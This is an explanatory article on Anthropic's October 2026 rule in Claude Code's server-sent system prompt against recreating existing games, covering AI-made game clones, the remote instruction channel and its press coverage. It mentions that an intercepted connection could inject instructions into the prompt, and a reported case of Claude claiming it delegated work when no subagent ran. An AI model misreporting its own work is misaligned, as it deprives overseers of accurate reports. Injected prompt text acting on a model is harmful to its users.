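# The rule against copying existing games in Claude Code's instructions, October and November 2026

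## Claude Code and the wave of AI-made game copies in 2026

On 30 October 2026, an X user called Chasm published two sentences that the AI company Anthropic had reportedly added around 27 October to the instructions for its coding agent, Claude Code. Under them, the agent should help with original games but should not rebuild a specific existing game, even under a new name. Takahashi (2026) reported in *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude* that Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed the addition on the day of Chasm's post and pointed to the company's ban on using Claude to infringe intellectual property.

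By then, people had spent the summer and autumn showing off games that AI had rebuilt for them, including some very famous ones. At least two studios had pulled back public tests of unreleased games.

### The agent, the model and the system prompt

Claude Code is a program that runs on the user's own computer. 林 (2026), in *Claude Code限制重製既有遊戲，原創開發仍可使用*, uses Anthropic's documentation to describe it as a tool that reads a project's code, edits its files and runs commands. Someone making a game describes in ordinary language what the game should do, lets Claude Code write the code, then plays the result and asks for changes.

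Opus 5.5, the Claude model that Osmani named in connection with the rule, is separate from Claude Code and runs on Anthropic's servers. It takes in text and images and returns text, and it cannot open a file on its own. Some of the text it returns is a request in a fixed format, such as to read a file or run a test. Claude Code carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next request. This loop makes the pair an "agent" rather than a chatbot that prints code for somebody else to paste. Claude Code can also start subagents, which are further sessions of the model that each have a smaller job, and the bigger game projects of 2026 used them heavily.

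Claude Code places a system prompt before the user's first message. This text sets out what the tool is for and how the model should behave, and most users never look at it. Changing it changes the agent's behaviour at once, with no retraining. 3DM's *Anthropic调整Claude Code指令 限制复刻特定既有游戏* (2026) points out that the new game rule steers the model towards refusing but does not affect its ability to write code. A different program that calls the same model with a different system prompt would therefore not carry the rule. Anthropic can also change part of the prompt from its servers, through a named remote setting called a feature flag, so the agent's behaviour may change from one day to the next even if the user has installed nothing new.

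### Five kinds of work under one word

Press reports on the rule use "clone", "remake", "port" and "decomp" rather loosely. The words refer to different kinds of projects, which vary in how much the maker takes from someone else's game.

An original game in a known genre borrows only the genre's conventions. Shooters share guns and crosshairs, and tower-defence games share waves of attackers, but the levels, characters, art and name are the maker's own. By October, coding agents had become good at making such games. Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, describes making four games within a few weeks without looking at any of the code. In Willison's experience, earlier models could produce something that looked like a game, but Opus 5.5 could also handle design, and asking it to make one of the games a lot more fun worked. In November, after the news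 of the rule, Christoph Salge tested how hard it was to make an original game, which the rule permits. Salge (2026), in *Escape from Earth*, describes giving Opus 5.5 a three-page concept from 2005 about an alien who crash-lands on prehistoric Earth. After 17 minutes, Opus 5.5 had produced a playable version with every feature in the concept. The game was too easy, and two further rounds of 10 and 30 minutes turned it into what Salge calls a respectable browser game.

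A recreation from scratch is new code that reproduces the rules, the look and perhaps the levels of a particular game. Its maker need not touch the original program. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that small developers complain about such recreations, and uses the software trade's term "clean room" for a copy whose maker never looks at the original code.

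A port makes an existing game run on a machine its publisher did not release it for. A PC port of *Bloodborne* with multiplayer and keyboard and mouse support went viral in October. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* notes that the port's credits revealed Claude had a part in almost every aspect of the work.

A game on a disc or cartridge is machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. Decompiling it means writing readable source code that does the same thing. *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, by the blogger gambiconf, defines the strict form, "matching" decompilation, as writing source that compiles to machine code identical to the original byte for byte. A looser method, static recompilation, mechanically translates the machine code for a new machine without producing most of the readable source.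 According to Koebler, speedrunners use this work to look for glitches, hobbyists use it to make ports, archivists use it to recover code that may otherwise be lost, and some people simply enjoy the puzzle.

A mod alters an existing game, and the player usually still needs a copy of that game. In *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games*, Bhutia (2026) mentions mods that put Mario in *Elden Ring* and *Minecraft* in *Skyrim*. ArkWeb, which a creator posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in October, goes further by merging two publishers' games, so that Spider-Man swings through the Gotham of *Batman: Arkham Knight*.

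These categories overlap. A port often starts from a decompilation, and a recreation can too. The overlap matters because the rule uses the word "recreation". GamesRadar+ expected the rule to stop ports and recompilations as well, but added that people might find a way around it.

### What agents could build, August to October

One of the smaller cases began in August, when Claude was having intermittent outages and Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar wanted a task hard enough to show whether it was stable. He had Claude make a clone of *Breakout*, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. He gave directions in conversation and supplied nothing from the original game. TechRadar's *A year ago, it took Claude AI and me hours to build* reports that the clone took five minutes, and readers could play it themselves. More than a year earlier, Ulanoff had spent hours guiding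 Claude through a copy of *Asteroids*, a game of similar age and size. Both games are simple, and descriptions of *Breakout* are easy to find, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly Claude could copy a larger game.

At the start of August, the investor Matt Shumer posted a browser shooter made with Claude Opus 5, along with the prompt behind it. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) found many such demos on X, a good number of them resembling *Call of Duty* or *Counter-Strike*, with joke titles like "Claude of Duty". Some creators used the Chinese model DeepSeek. According to 新智元's *Opus 5一夜手搓3A级游戏，狂烧6.9亿Token* (2026), Shumer's prompt had three paragraphs. In the first, he asked for a shooter at the level of *Call of Duty* in everything from textures to physics. In the second, he told the main agent to split the work among subagents and keep looping. In the third,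 he assigned another subagent to compare each piece with the real benchmark, name the biggest gap and send the work back.

According to the same article, one 3D game used 690 million tokens (the word fragments in which providers meter a model's work) and cost $423, while a bicycle road-racing game cost $863. A *Fallout* game took a day of running and fitted into a single 2.3-megabyte file, with an open map, the series' wrist computer and characters with full dialogue trees. It is not obvious whether such games are recreations. "Claude of Duty" used a real game as its benchmark but was not meant to reproduce that game's levels or story, while the *Fallout* project is much closer to being a recreation.

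Opus 5.5 came out in September, and by the 24th its users were showing clones of *Dark Souls*, *Marvel's Spider-Man* and *Super Mario Bros.* made overnight. GRYOnline.pl's *Nowy model sztucznej inteligencji tworzy całe „gry” w ciągu jednej nocy* collected these clones, putting the word "games" in quotation marks. On 9 October, Parker's (2026) *Vibe-Coded Browser Ports Of Games Work Perfectly, Unfortunately* reported that *Halo: Combat Evolved*, *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, *Call of Duty: Black Ops*, *Skate 3* and many others had been decompiled and ported to web browsers, where they seemed to run perfectly. Unlike the August shooters, which imitated a kind of game, these ports were the games themselves.

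As news of the rule spread, so did someone's claim that Opus 5.5 had rebuilt *Terraria* overnight. *Terraria* is a large two-dimensional game of digging, building and fighting. 3DM reports the claim secondhand in one sentence, without saying what the user gave the model or how much of *Terraria* the result contained. One night is believable given the other cases, but "rebuilt" could mean a full game with its hundreds of items or a patch of diggable ground with a familiar-looking hero.

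### An answer key for the agent

A better-documented project from the same weeks helps explain why existing games came out so well. The Reddit user drdrdator asked Opus 5.5, in a single prompt, for a browser remake of the city-building game *SimCity 2000* with the complete game logic of the original. *City 2026* (SecurityDog, 2026) retells the developer's account. The model ran the old Macintosh program through Ghidra, a decompiler, and translated the code function by function, with 27 subagents sharing the work, so it did not have to guess at the rules. A first version was running after about two hours, and the whole project took a few days.

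The model then tested its own work without anyone having to play the game. It set up an emulator, software that imitates the old Mac's processor, to run the original code beside the new code. According to the developer, the two were in the same state after 10,000 days of game time. If the copy had collected the wrong tax in some month, the numbers would have differed, and the model could have traced the error to a function and fixed it.

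That is most of the reason why rebuilding suits an agent. An agent can keep going for hours without help only if it can find out for itself whether the last step worked, and a finished game is a complete answer key. An original game has no such key, because only a player can tell whether it is any good. (Salge had a friend play the first version, and that is how the two of them learned it was too easy.)

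Matching decompilation has the strictest test of all. The agent writes source code for one function of the old program, compiles it with the same compiler and settings, and compares the bytes. If they differ, the agent can see where and try again. Willison (2025) relayed an account by Chris Lewis, who used Claude this way on *Snowboard Kids 2*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game. For Lewis, a match meant the same registers and the same order of instructions. The method has still taken work. gambiconf spent a year studying the problem and building tools, and reached a 74% match rate on a benchmark of functions. gambiconf then used Claude Code on *Klonoa: Empire of Dreams*, a Game Boy Advance game with unusually long functions, where the headline figure was 51% of the game.

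Checking is less reliable when the only reference is visual. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave Opus 5 the opening paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings* and about $10 worth of tokens, and after two hours it had built a 3D scene in 5,500 lines of code. According to 新智元, Karpathy said language models could not yet watch video or play a game themselves. The model had to judge its progress from still screenshots, and it got the scene wrong several times. The critic in Shumer's prompt had a similar limitation. Clones made from visuals alone therefore probably look right but play wrong more often than translations like the *SimCity* one, though nobody seems to have measured this.

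Lewis also wanted simple, readable code that a programmer of the Nintendo 64 era might plausibly have written. Even a byte-for-byte match cannot show that the code meets this standard.

### The closing of decomp.dev

This gap between the score and the craft harmed hobbyists. On 15 October, Encounter, the pseudonymous administrator of Decomp.dev, announced that the site was closing. It had hosted tools and files for decompilation projects and shown how far each had got. Koebler reports that Encounter had designed it as a kind of game, in which watching a percentage rise kept volunteers motivated through years of work. Once a model could raise the percentage by itself, people turned up who only wanted to spend tokens and see the number rise.

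Other complaints were worse. Encounter could no longer tell whether people or AI led a project. Newcomers copied a project's open code, had AI finish it and gave little or nothing back, which Encounter calls "hostile forks". Others raced to release a barely working port of a game while volunteers were still decompiling it properly. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the site on "bad actors" who abuse open-source decompilations.

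Encounter did not blame the technology itself. The farewell note says that recent models, including GPT-6-Astra, follow complex directions better and write more natural code, and that they speed the work up considerably when people guide and review them. *AI利用による悪用を防ぎきれない…ゲームの“合法”リバースエンジニアリングコミュニティが段階的に活動終了* (焦生肉, 2026) reports the same position, that AI is very useful in the right hands but that defining good and bad use, and policing the difference, is very hard. Claude drew most of the headlines, but a rule inside Claude Code does not affect decompilation with a competitor's product, such as OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra.

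People who care about old games have reasons both to welcome and to dislike AI-made ports. Read Only Memo's *decompilation projects and n64 recompiled list* calls decompilation a new frontier for preservation, because companies have lost the source code of many older games or keep it locked away. Bhutia cites an estimate that about 87% of games from before 2010 are "critically endangered", and says that some in the field welcomed AI for that reason. A rough AI port looks like a gain if nobody would otherwise port the game. But the speed and carelessness of the new work put many others off. Read Only Memo announces an update to its list with "lots of slop added", and GamesRadar+ reported that the developers of *Zelda* and *Banjo* PC ports had harshly criticised an AI-made recompilation of *Banjo-Tooie*. Those developers make unofficial ports themselves, so they are unlikely to have been objecting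 to copying.

### Studios and Steam

Studios worried that their games would be copied before release. Digital Sun, the maker of *Moonlighter*, was preparing *ReVamp*, in which Dracula builds and defends a castle, for release in March 2027. On 19 October it dropped plans for a large playtest on Steam, the main shop for PC games, and announced a small one on its Discord server from 29 October. *AI Cloning Threatens To End Public Playtests For Video Games* (Walker, 2026) quotes the studio as saying it had seen news of games "reverse-engineered, cloned and published before the original is even out". According to 林, the studio thought it too risky to give a build to tens of thousands of players months before launch.

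Digital Sun postponed its public test and hoped to hold it around January, though several outlets wrote that the studio had cancelled it. Games Jobs Direct's *ReVamp Developer Digital Sun Restricts Playtest Over AI Cloning Fears* (2026) also points out that the studio never alleged that anyone had copied *ReVamp*. The decision is good evidence of fear in the industry, but it doesn't show how common copying was.

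Alliance Arts went further and cancelled the public demo of *Drunken Goddess Reflux*, a drinking game modelled on Russian roulette and played against a female demon. The demo was due on 19 October, and the studio offered a closed session for a limited number of players instead. *A Game Studio Has Cancelled Their Steam Demo* (Parreno, 2026) reproduces the notice, which is about imitation of the game's presentation and play and does not mention its code. A closed session helps against such imitation only as long as nobody outside it sees much of the game, because a clean-room copyist can work from a video.

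Both studios gave up the attention a free demo can bring. Small teams rely on demos to get their games noticed, as Digital Sun said in its notice, where it also hoped that platforms would keep strengthening protections for original work. Competition was growing too. Walker counts over 8,000 demos in Steam's October festival of upcoming games, double the number in March.

Owners of established games could turn to lawyers. In September the publisher Jagex moved at once against a clone of its *RuneScape*, according to GamesRadar+'s *ChatGPT employee makes a "RuneScape clone," immediately gets slapped by Jagex lawyers*. A small studio with an unreleased game has less legal leverage, and on Steam it depends largely on Valve, which runs the store. GamesRadar+ reported Valve's advice that developers could fight AI clones by not "relying on a single mechanic" that is easy to copy. *ReVamp* might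 already meet that standard because its building and defence interlock, but *Drunken Goddess Reflux* is about choosing one of three glasses and would need a fundamentally different design.

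## How Anthropic's servers came to add text to Claude Code's prompt, May to July 2026

Anthropic's servers added the game rule to Claude Code's system prompt in October, using a mechanism that users had discovered in May. Another sentence in the same part of the prompt had already caused some of them to lose hours of work in July.

### From the server to the prompt

Claude Code assembles its system prompt from named sections. The *cluster tracker*, a list of Claude Code faults kept by the user yurukusa, names three of these sections, which deal with wordiness, thinking and caution before acting. Since version 2.1.150, released in May 2026, the prompt has also included a section whose text comes from Anthropic's servers.

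When the user starts Claude Code, the program downloads the current values of its feature flags from Anthropic's servers and saves them in a settings file on the user's computer. Many flags are on/off switches, but the one called tengu_heron_brook holds text. When Claude Code builds the system prompt, it adds any saved text from this flag as a section alongside the others. The model receives this section with the rest of its instructions.

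In *Tell HN*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, matheusmoreira (2026) found that the program refreshes the flag every 60 seconds in the background, so new text can reach a session that is already running. The post also describes a second source, a separate reply that the program requests at startup and saves to disk. Either one could supply text for the prompt, though later reports are mostly about the flag.

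Different users can get different flag values. The 10 August entry in Claude Code's changelog, a public list of what changes in each release, mentions a bug in which the program evaluated flags without the user's subscription tier (Anthropic, 2026). At least some flags must therefore depend on what the customer pays for. Two people with the same version of Claude Code may be working with different instructions, which they couldn't tell from the version number.

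### Issue 62061 and Anthropic's reply

matheusmoreira came across the channel through a habit of editing the system prompt. After each upgrade, matheusmoreira has Claude take the new program apart and look for prompt text worth changing. Earlier versions already had a place in the code for outside text, but it always came back empty. Checking one version after another showed that 2.1.150 was the first in which it worked.

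Anthropic's changelog entry for 23 May reads in full "Internal infrastructure improvements (no user-facing changes)". matheusmoreira called that quite an understatement. It may have been literally true that day, since the post shows that the program could now receive text but doesn't reproduce any text that had arrived. The same line appears for another release on 31 May, so it looks like a stock phrase. Still, readers couldn't have learned from it that their agent's instructions could now change between releases.

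The finding was on Claude Code's public GitHub issue tracker by 24 May, as issue 62061. An Anthropic employee replied the same day, and yurukusa quotes the employee as writing, "We sometimes run experiments on changes to our system prompt." According to VPNLab's *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* (2026), the employee also said that the company sometimes tests a prompt change on some users to see how it affects quality before giving it to everyone. The employee added that users can opt out of these experiments.

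According to VPNLab, one of the two settings for opting out also turns off usage reporting, error reports and automatic updates, so a user who wanted a stable prompt might have to install bug fixes by hand. Text already saved on the computer can also stay there after the user opts out. The *Environment variables* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation has a section on features that stop working when the program no longer fetches flags. On 6 November Anthropic added a separate switch that stops the fetching but leaves usage reporting on. Every flag then uses its built-in default.

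A researcher also raised a security concern about the channel.

yurukusa accepts that Anthropic built the channel on purpose and objects to something else, which is that Claude Code keeps no record of what has come through it. The settings file holds the latest text, and the next text replaces it. Suppose a bank's coding agent changes a payment system in June and an auditor asks in September what instructions it had at the time. The bank has the agent's log and its own project files, but it can't reconstruct that section of the prompt. Opting out prevents the problem in future and does nothing for June.

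Few people seem to have worried about this in May. By the 28th the issue had about 46 reactions, while the tracker's most popular feature request had more than 5,000.

### The subagent line of July

On 24 July, Opus 5 became the default Opus model in Claude Code. According to that day's changelog, subagents could now start their own subagents up to three levels deep, up from one. For some users, the agent delegated less, even though the higher limit suggested it would delegate more.

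That day a user filed issue 80988, about version 2.1.219, reporting in its title that the heron_brook section of the prompt contained the instruction "Do not call the AgentTool unless the user requested it". The main session calls the Agent tool to start a subagent, so the instruction told Opus 5 to do all the work itself unless the user asked for a subagent. The changelog did not mention the instruction.

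The exception for user requests was mostly broad enough for people typing their own prompts. Mercer (2026), in *Claude Code Opus 5 Not Using Subagents?*, advises users to name the subagent they want in the prompt. It was less clear whether the exception covered standing instructions. Many teams keep a file in their project that tells Claude Code how to work there, and it may require, for instance, that a subagent review every large change. The model had to decide whether a rule that a colleague wrote months earlier counted as a request from the current user, and VPNLab reports that the line overrode project settings that required subagents. Mercer suggests rewriting such a rule so that it first states plainly that the user is requesting the Agent tool, and then lists the cases.

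This was worst for automated jobs, where nobody is present to make the request. It was also hard to notice, because a main session that ignores a rule about delegation can do the work itself without crashing or printing an error. Mercer lists a case in which Claude reports that it delegated a task when no subagent ran. If the missing subagent was supposed to review the work, the result looks much like a review that found no problems.

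Developers filed several reports of broken automation and wasted hours before they found the cause. They found it by asking Claude Code whether its system prompt contained instructions on a particular topic, and it quoted the extra section. The model can do this because the system prompt is part of its input. It can misquote, though, so the saved settings file is a better check for anyone who knows where to find it.

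Accounts differ on where the line was stored. Enterprise DNA's *A Reddit user found a hardcoded instruction telling Opus 5 not to* calls it hardcoded, which would mean that it shipped inside the program. The GitHub issue places it in the section that the server fills, and VPNLab also treats it as text from the server. The GitHub account is more specific and probably right, but the line could also have been default text that came with version 2.1.219. The difference matters to users because going back to an older version can remove a hardcoded line but may not remove text sent by the server.

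It is also unclear how long the line lasted. According to Mercer, the issue was still open on 31 July. VPNLab cites a 29 October comment saying that the latest releases no longer have the line. The line could have disappeared within days of Mercer's guide or lasted another three months.

Anthropic probably added the line to limit costs. Each subagent uses its own tokens, and on the day the line came to light, Anthropic introduced a default guideline of fewer than 15 agents for "dynamic workflows", its feature for running large teams of them.

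### A shorter prompt for newer models

Also on 24 July, Anthropic published a blog post titled *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. The company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, and the post told developers how to apply the lesson to their own prompts. Part of this change was already public, as Anthropic's changelog for 28 May had announced a "lean system prompt" as the default for all models except Haiku, Sonnet, and Opus 4.7 and earlier.

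Willison's notes from a July interview about Claude Code help explain the cut. According to them, examples in a system prompt are no longer good practice with the newest models, and long lists of things not to do can make those models' work worse. The likely reason is that writers add such rules to stop particular mistakes by weaker models. A stronger model may no longer make the mistake but still follows the rule, even in cases the writer didn't foresee.

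That fairly describes what happened with subagents. Somebody presumably wanted to stop Opus 5 from starting them needlessly, but the sentence they added also stopped it from starting the ones that teams had asked for in their project files. This was only one prohibition, and a company can cut most of a prompt and still want a rule or two about cost. But any addition matters more after the cut, because a new sentence takes up five times as large a share of a prompt that is one-fifth its former length.

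Anthropic explained the cut in a blog post, but users had to find the subagent line themselves. Enterprise DNA noticed both changes and advised companies to tie their prompts to a specific model version and test every upgrade. That advice is sensible, but it offers little protection against text that can change without an upgrade.

### Quiet changes and announced ones

Anthropic had a good reason to want to test prompt changes. For two months in the spring, users had complained that Claude Code was getting worse, and in April the company published a post-mortem. According to Willison's summary of 24 April (Willison, 2026), the company traced the problems to three separate faults in the program around the models, not to the models themselves. One was a new instruction in the system prompt. According to *Anthropic publishes Claude Code post‑mortem and issues fixes* (2026), it limited the model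 to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final response, and it lowered Claude Code's score on Anthropic's internal evaluations by 3%. That loss would be hard to predict by reading the instruction, because a request to be brief looks harmless.

If Anthropic had first tried that line on a small share of users, most people would not have received it. There is also a reason not to announce such a trial, since people who know that their prompt has changed may start seeing faults everywhere or work differently. A flag is faster to withdraw too, because it can change on every connected computer in about a minute, while withdrawing a line that ships with the program means making a new release and waiting for people to install it.

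The July case weakens the argument from speed. If the line did come from the server, Anthropic could have removed it almost at once, yet the issue was still open a week later. The case also shows a limit of testing. A line that saves most users some tokens but breaks the work of the few who depend on subagents could easily pass a trial that measures average quality, and those few users most need to be told about it.

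*Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, by Antunovic, argues that users should be told. When Anthropic changes the agent's behaviour from its servers, the change has no version number or changelog entry, and it goes straight into any automated system built on Claude Code. For example, a company might depend on Claude Code to label the code it contributes. If the instruction about labels changed remotely, the company might find out only much later, when somebody went through the history. Antunovic also uses the article to promote LucidShark, an open-source tool for checking an agent's output, and so has a reason to overstate the worry, but the hours that developers lost in July support it. A programmer whose automation breaks overnight will start looking for the cause in the wrong place if the version and the project files are unchanged.

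Antunovic's advice to keep the team's own rules in the project file, where a remote update cannot overwrite them, holds up less well. In July the model stopped following these files even though they had not changed. Antunovic's other suggestion, to check the agent's output with a separate program, would still work.

The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, Claude Code had been checking whether users with an active proxy were in China or connected to a Chinese AI lab. It reported the result through barely visible changes to the system prompt. Anthropic withdrew the feature after a Reddit user exposed it. The checks were part of the program and were unrelated to tengu_heron_brook, but users who had read about them had another reason to distrust Anthropic over an unexplained line in the prompt.

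The flag is in one respect more open than the alternatives, because text sent through it is saved in a readable file on the user's own machine, which is why people keep finding it. Anthropic also runs the models on its own servers and could restrict their behaviour there, where no user would see the text. Because users can find the text in the file, Anthropic gains very little by not announcing it once a trial is over.

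A published log would meet most of the objections. Anthropic's *System Prompts* already lists updates to the core prompts of claude.ai and the phone apps. For Claude Code, the company could add an entry whenever a change goes out to everyone, which would keep trials blind while they last. The program could also save a dated copy of each text it receives, which would answer yurukusa's auditor too.

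The employee's explanation in May, which was about experiments and quality, fits the April post-mortem well. It also fits the subagent line if that line was a trial. It fits poorly with text that limits what customers may build, such as the game rule, because testing how well an agent codes can't settle what a company ought to allow.

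## How the game rule was found, 27 to 31 October 2026

The game rule became public on 30 October, when Chasm posted a screenshot on X and said that Anthropic was cracking down on rewrites of video games. VPNLab's *Claude Code reportedly blocks game clones* describes the screenshot as a Claude Code configuration file and reports that the post had passed 1.2 million views by the evening. Anthropic had announced nothing, so the press had little other information for much of that day.

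### What the screenshot could support

Chasm quoted the two sentences and named tengu_heron_brook as the flag that carried them. Chasm also wrote that they had come from Anthropic's servers around 27 October and that no setting turned them off. The screenshot supports some of these claims much better than others.

The post's evidence is strongest for the rule's wording and the flag, because one picture of the settings file can show both. However, anyone could edit the file before taking the picture. The flag's name made the post more believable because users had traced the flag in May and described what it did, though a forger could have read their threads. It helped more that any Claude Code user could check their own copy of the file.

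Chasm said the text came from Anthropic's servers, inferring this from the flag, which normally gets its value from them. However, VPNLab mentions a researcher's demonstration that someone who intercepts the connection could replace Anthropic's text with their own instructions. Nobody seems to have suggested that this happened to Chasm, and Addy Osmani's post for Anthropic later that day settled who had written the sentences.

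The evidence for the date of 27 October is weaker. The settings file holds only the latest text, so a picture of it cannot show when that text arrived. Chasm may have kept older copies of the file or heard from other users, but the post gives no basis for the date, and the word "around" suggests that it is an estimate. Later reports repeat the date without adding evidence.

### The posting times

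The times of the two posts are much more certain, because X builds the time into each post's number. The number starts with a count of milliseconds since a moment in November 2010, and its last 22 binary digits distinguish posts made in the same millisecond. Dividing by 4,194,304 (2^22) and rounding down removes those digits. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 then converts the count to milliseconds since the start of 1970, the usual starting point for computer clocks.

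| | Chasm's post | Osmani's post |
|---|---|---|
| Post number | 2116062991686721968 | 2116213240363729013 |
| Divided by 4,194,304, rounded down | 504,508,731,767 | 504,544,553,843 |
| Milliseconds since 1970 | 1,793,343,706,424 | 1,793,379,528,500 |
| Time on 30 October (UTC) | 07:01:46 | 16:58:48 |

Anthropic's confirmation therefore came nine hours and 57 minutes after Chasm's post.

Chasm's post went up less than two minutes after midnight on 30 October, Pacific time. 3DM, which took its report from the Japanese site 4Gamer, gives that date for the discovery. But Chasm must have seen the text before posting about it, so the discovery probably happened on 29 October Pacific time, if not earlier.

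Chasm estimated that the rule arrived around 27 October, and the earliest known public report of it is the post of 30 October. If the estimate is right, some people worked under the rule for about three days before anyone published it. 3DM keeps the two dates apart. *Claude Code ya no te va a recrear un juego que existe* (Morri, 2026) omits the "around" and mentions the rule's arrival on 27 October and Chasm's detection of it in the same sentence, which could lead readers to think that Chasm found it that day.

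### What "found in the code" means

On 31 October the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported, in the summary of *Anthropic, Claude'un mevcut oyunları yeniden oluşturmasını yasakladı*, that the rule had come to light in Claude Code's code. This wording suggests that somebody had found the ban in the program's source code, whereas Chasm's screenshot showed a settings file in which the program had saved text from a server. The Russian games site PlayGround.ru came closer to what the screenshot showed, reporting in *Claude Code ограничил воссоздание существующих игр* (2026) that users had found a separate system instruction.

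Some readers may have had a real leak in mind. At the end of March, Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, which went to the public registry where developers download software. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that this exposed unreleased features and the tool's full architecture. It was the second such leak in just over a year.

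The game rule did not come from that leak, which happened seven months before Chasm's post and nearly two months before the server channel started working. Even a complete copy of the current source might not have contained the rule, because the server supplies the flag's text.

The confusion is understandable. The 2026 article *how claude code builds a system prompt*, from the week of the leak, explains that outsiders could already extract a finished prompt from a company's app but could not see how the app had put it together. A user who finds a new sentence in the finished prompt therefore knows that the model received it, but may not know where it came from.

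Another Turkish report, *Claude oyun yasağı* (Öztürk, 2026), is harder to dismiss. Öztürk also writes that the rule appeared in Claude Code's code, specifically in version 2.1.314, and that the restriction could reportedly be switched on for Opus 5.5 alone or for every model in the application. That sounds like a description of the program's logic from somebody who had taken it apart, as matheusmoreira did in May.

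Both accounts could be true. Version 2.1.314 might contain the conditions that decide which models get the text, while the text itself comes from the server. It might also contain its own copy of the rule. But Öztürk doesn't say who examined the program or reproduce any of its code, so there is better evidence that the rule is in the server setting shown in Chasm's screenshot.

### An installation without the rule

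On 30 October, VPNLab checked one installation of Claude Code, version 2.1.310, and found no value for tengu_heron_brook among the saved server settings. It concluded that the rule had not reached every user.

That is a reasonable conclusion if Chasm's screenshot is real. One empty setting shows that Anthropic had not sent the text to every installation through this flag. It is weak evidence against Chasm's account, because Anthropic sometimes tries prompt changes on some users first. It also doesn't show how many people had the rule.

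This copy might have lacked the text for several ordinary reasons. Its owner might have been outside a trial group, or on a subscription that did not get the text. The version was older than the one Öztürk names. Anthropic tied the rule to Opus 5.5, and the copy may have been using a different model, which VPNLab does not report.

The check also covered only one of the two routes that matheusmoreira had described. A rule about games could still have reached the prompt by the other, so an empty flag does not quite prove that there was none. Asking the agent whether its instructions mentioned games would have helped to rule this out, but VPNLab, which recommends this to its readers, does not report trying it.

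Some evidence of the rule also came from outside Chasm's computer. Öztürk describes a test in which Claude refused to recreate *Pokémon Diamond* and referred to the new rules. The refusal alone would be weak evidence, since a model may decline because of its training. The reference to the rules makes it more likely that the text was in that session's prompt, although Öztürk does not name the tester or give Claude's exact words.

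### Whether users could turn it off

A screenshot can show that a rule is present, but not that no switch for it exists anywhere. As VPNLab pointed out, Chasm's claim that there was no switch conflicts with the Anthropic employee's reply in May that users could opt out of prompt experiments.

The contradiction is less direct than VPNLab suggests, because the employee was talking about experiments and nobody had shown that the game rule was one. The method should still work if the text arrived only through the flag, since a program that doesn't fetch flags can't receive new text through them, whatever the text is for. But a copy already saved on the computer could survive the opt-out, and so could a rule built into the program, if version 2.1.314 had one.

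None of the reports from 30 and 31 October describes a test of whether opting out and deleting the saved copy removes the rule. VPNLab explains how to opt out and search for leftover copies, but it couldn't test these steps because its own installation didn't have the rule. In a proper test, a user whose computer had the text would opt out, delete the saved copy, restart Claude Code and ask the agent to quote any instructions about games. This would take a few minutes, and readers would have learned more from it than from another comparison of Chasm's words with the employee's.

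Chasm may have meant only that Claude Code offered no switch for this particular rule, which is probably true, since the known opt-out stops all of the experiments at once. If Chasm meant that users could not avoid the text at all, the claim is probably false. Even users who avoided the text might not get a finished clone, because, as VPNLab notes, opting out does not change Anthropic's Usage Policy or any checks on the company's servers. Morri was still repeating the claim on 2 November, attributing it to Chasm.

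### From X to the press

The games site Gameranx published the story at 10:54 UTC, less than four hours after Chasm's post and six hours before Osmani's. Its article, *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026), copied out Chasm's text and linked the flag to the Hacker News discussion from May. Gameranx's readers already had reason to care about the subject, because the site had just reported that the games platform Roblox was deleting AI-made ports of *Halo* and *Left 4 Dead*.

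Parreno also introduced an error. The article connects the rule to an Anthropic announcement that Claude would assess itself as a safety check on every instruction, and suggests that this check would catch intellectual property infringement and anything else illegal. Parreno acknowledges that Anthropic was talking about cyberattacks, but extends the check to copied games, which nothing in Chasm's post supports. Chasm had found two sentences about games in a prompt, but a reader of the article could conclude that Claude now examined every request for legality.

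The Russian technology sites Habr and 3DNews carried the story on the same day, as did Crypto Briefing. According to VPNLab, neither Habr nor Crypto Briefing had a statement from Anthropic. Crypto Briefing's headline still stated as fact that Anthropic had quietly blocked Claude Code from recreating games, while VPNLab used "reportedly" in its headline. PlayGround.ru was already following a story about Anthropic tightening Claude's limits on copies of software and games. It presented the instruction as a new detail in that story and put the decompilation community's worries in its headline.

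Where these reports quote or date the rule, they rely on the same post, so their number shows how fast the story spread but adds little evidence that the rule existed. VPNLab was one of the few to check an installation, and it did not find the rule.

News of the confirmation spread more slowly. VPNLab's report of 30 October, which cited an evening view count, said that Anthropic had not commented. VPNLab may have published it just before Osmani's post, which went up at about six in the evening in central Europe. Öztürk's report appeared at 10:43 UTC on 31 October, nearly 18 hours after the confirmation. It said that Anthropic had not yet explained how far the restriction went and that it was unclear which models it covered, although Osmani had already named Opus 5.5.

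American coverage also lagged. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, also from 31 October, credits Chasm for the wording and says the rule "allegedly" instructs the model. It suggests that Anthropic wanted to limit a flood of cracked and cloned games, and mentions scammers who had threatened to turn developers' demos into complete games before the originals were finished. The article says only that the rule "may" be connected to users' reports of blocked reverse-engineering, but its headline announces "sweeping new restrictions" on both cloning and reverse-engineering without qualification.

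## What the two sentences allow and forbid

The game rule is 34 words long and does not mention ports, decompilation or reverse engineering. But Parreno mentioned ports and decompilations in a headline, and Leong (2026) added reverse engineering in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*. The rule forbids only a "recreation", so its effect on such projects depends on how the model applies that word.

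### Clause by clause

The first sentence, which opens with "Do build", covers what the model should build. This is a sensible way to begin a restriction, because a model given only a ban may also refuse work that merely resembles what is banned.

The first item is "original games". The text doesn't define "original", and hardly any game is original in all its parts. The next item, "games in a genre", partly addresses this by allowing shared conventions.

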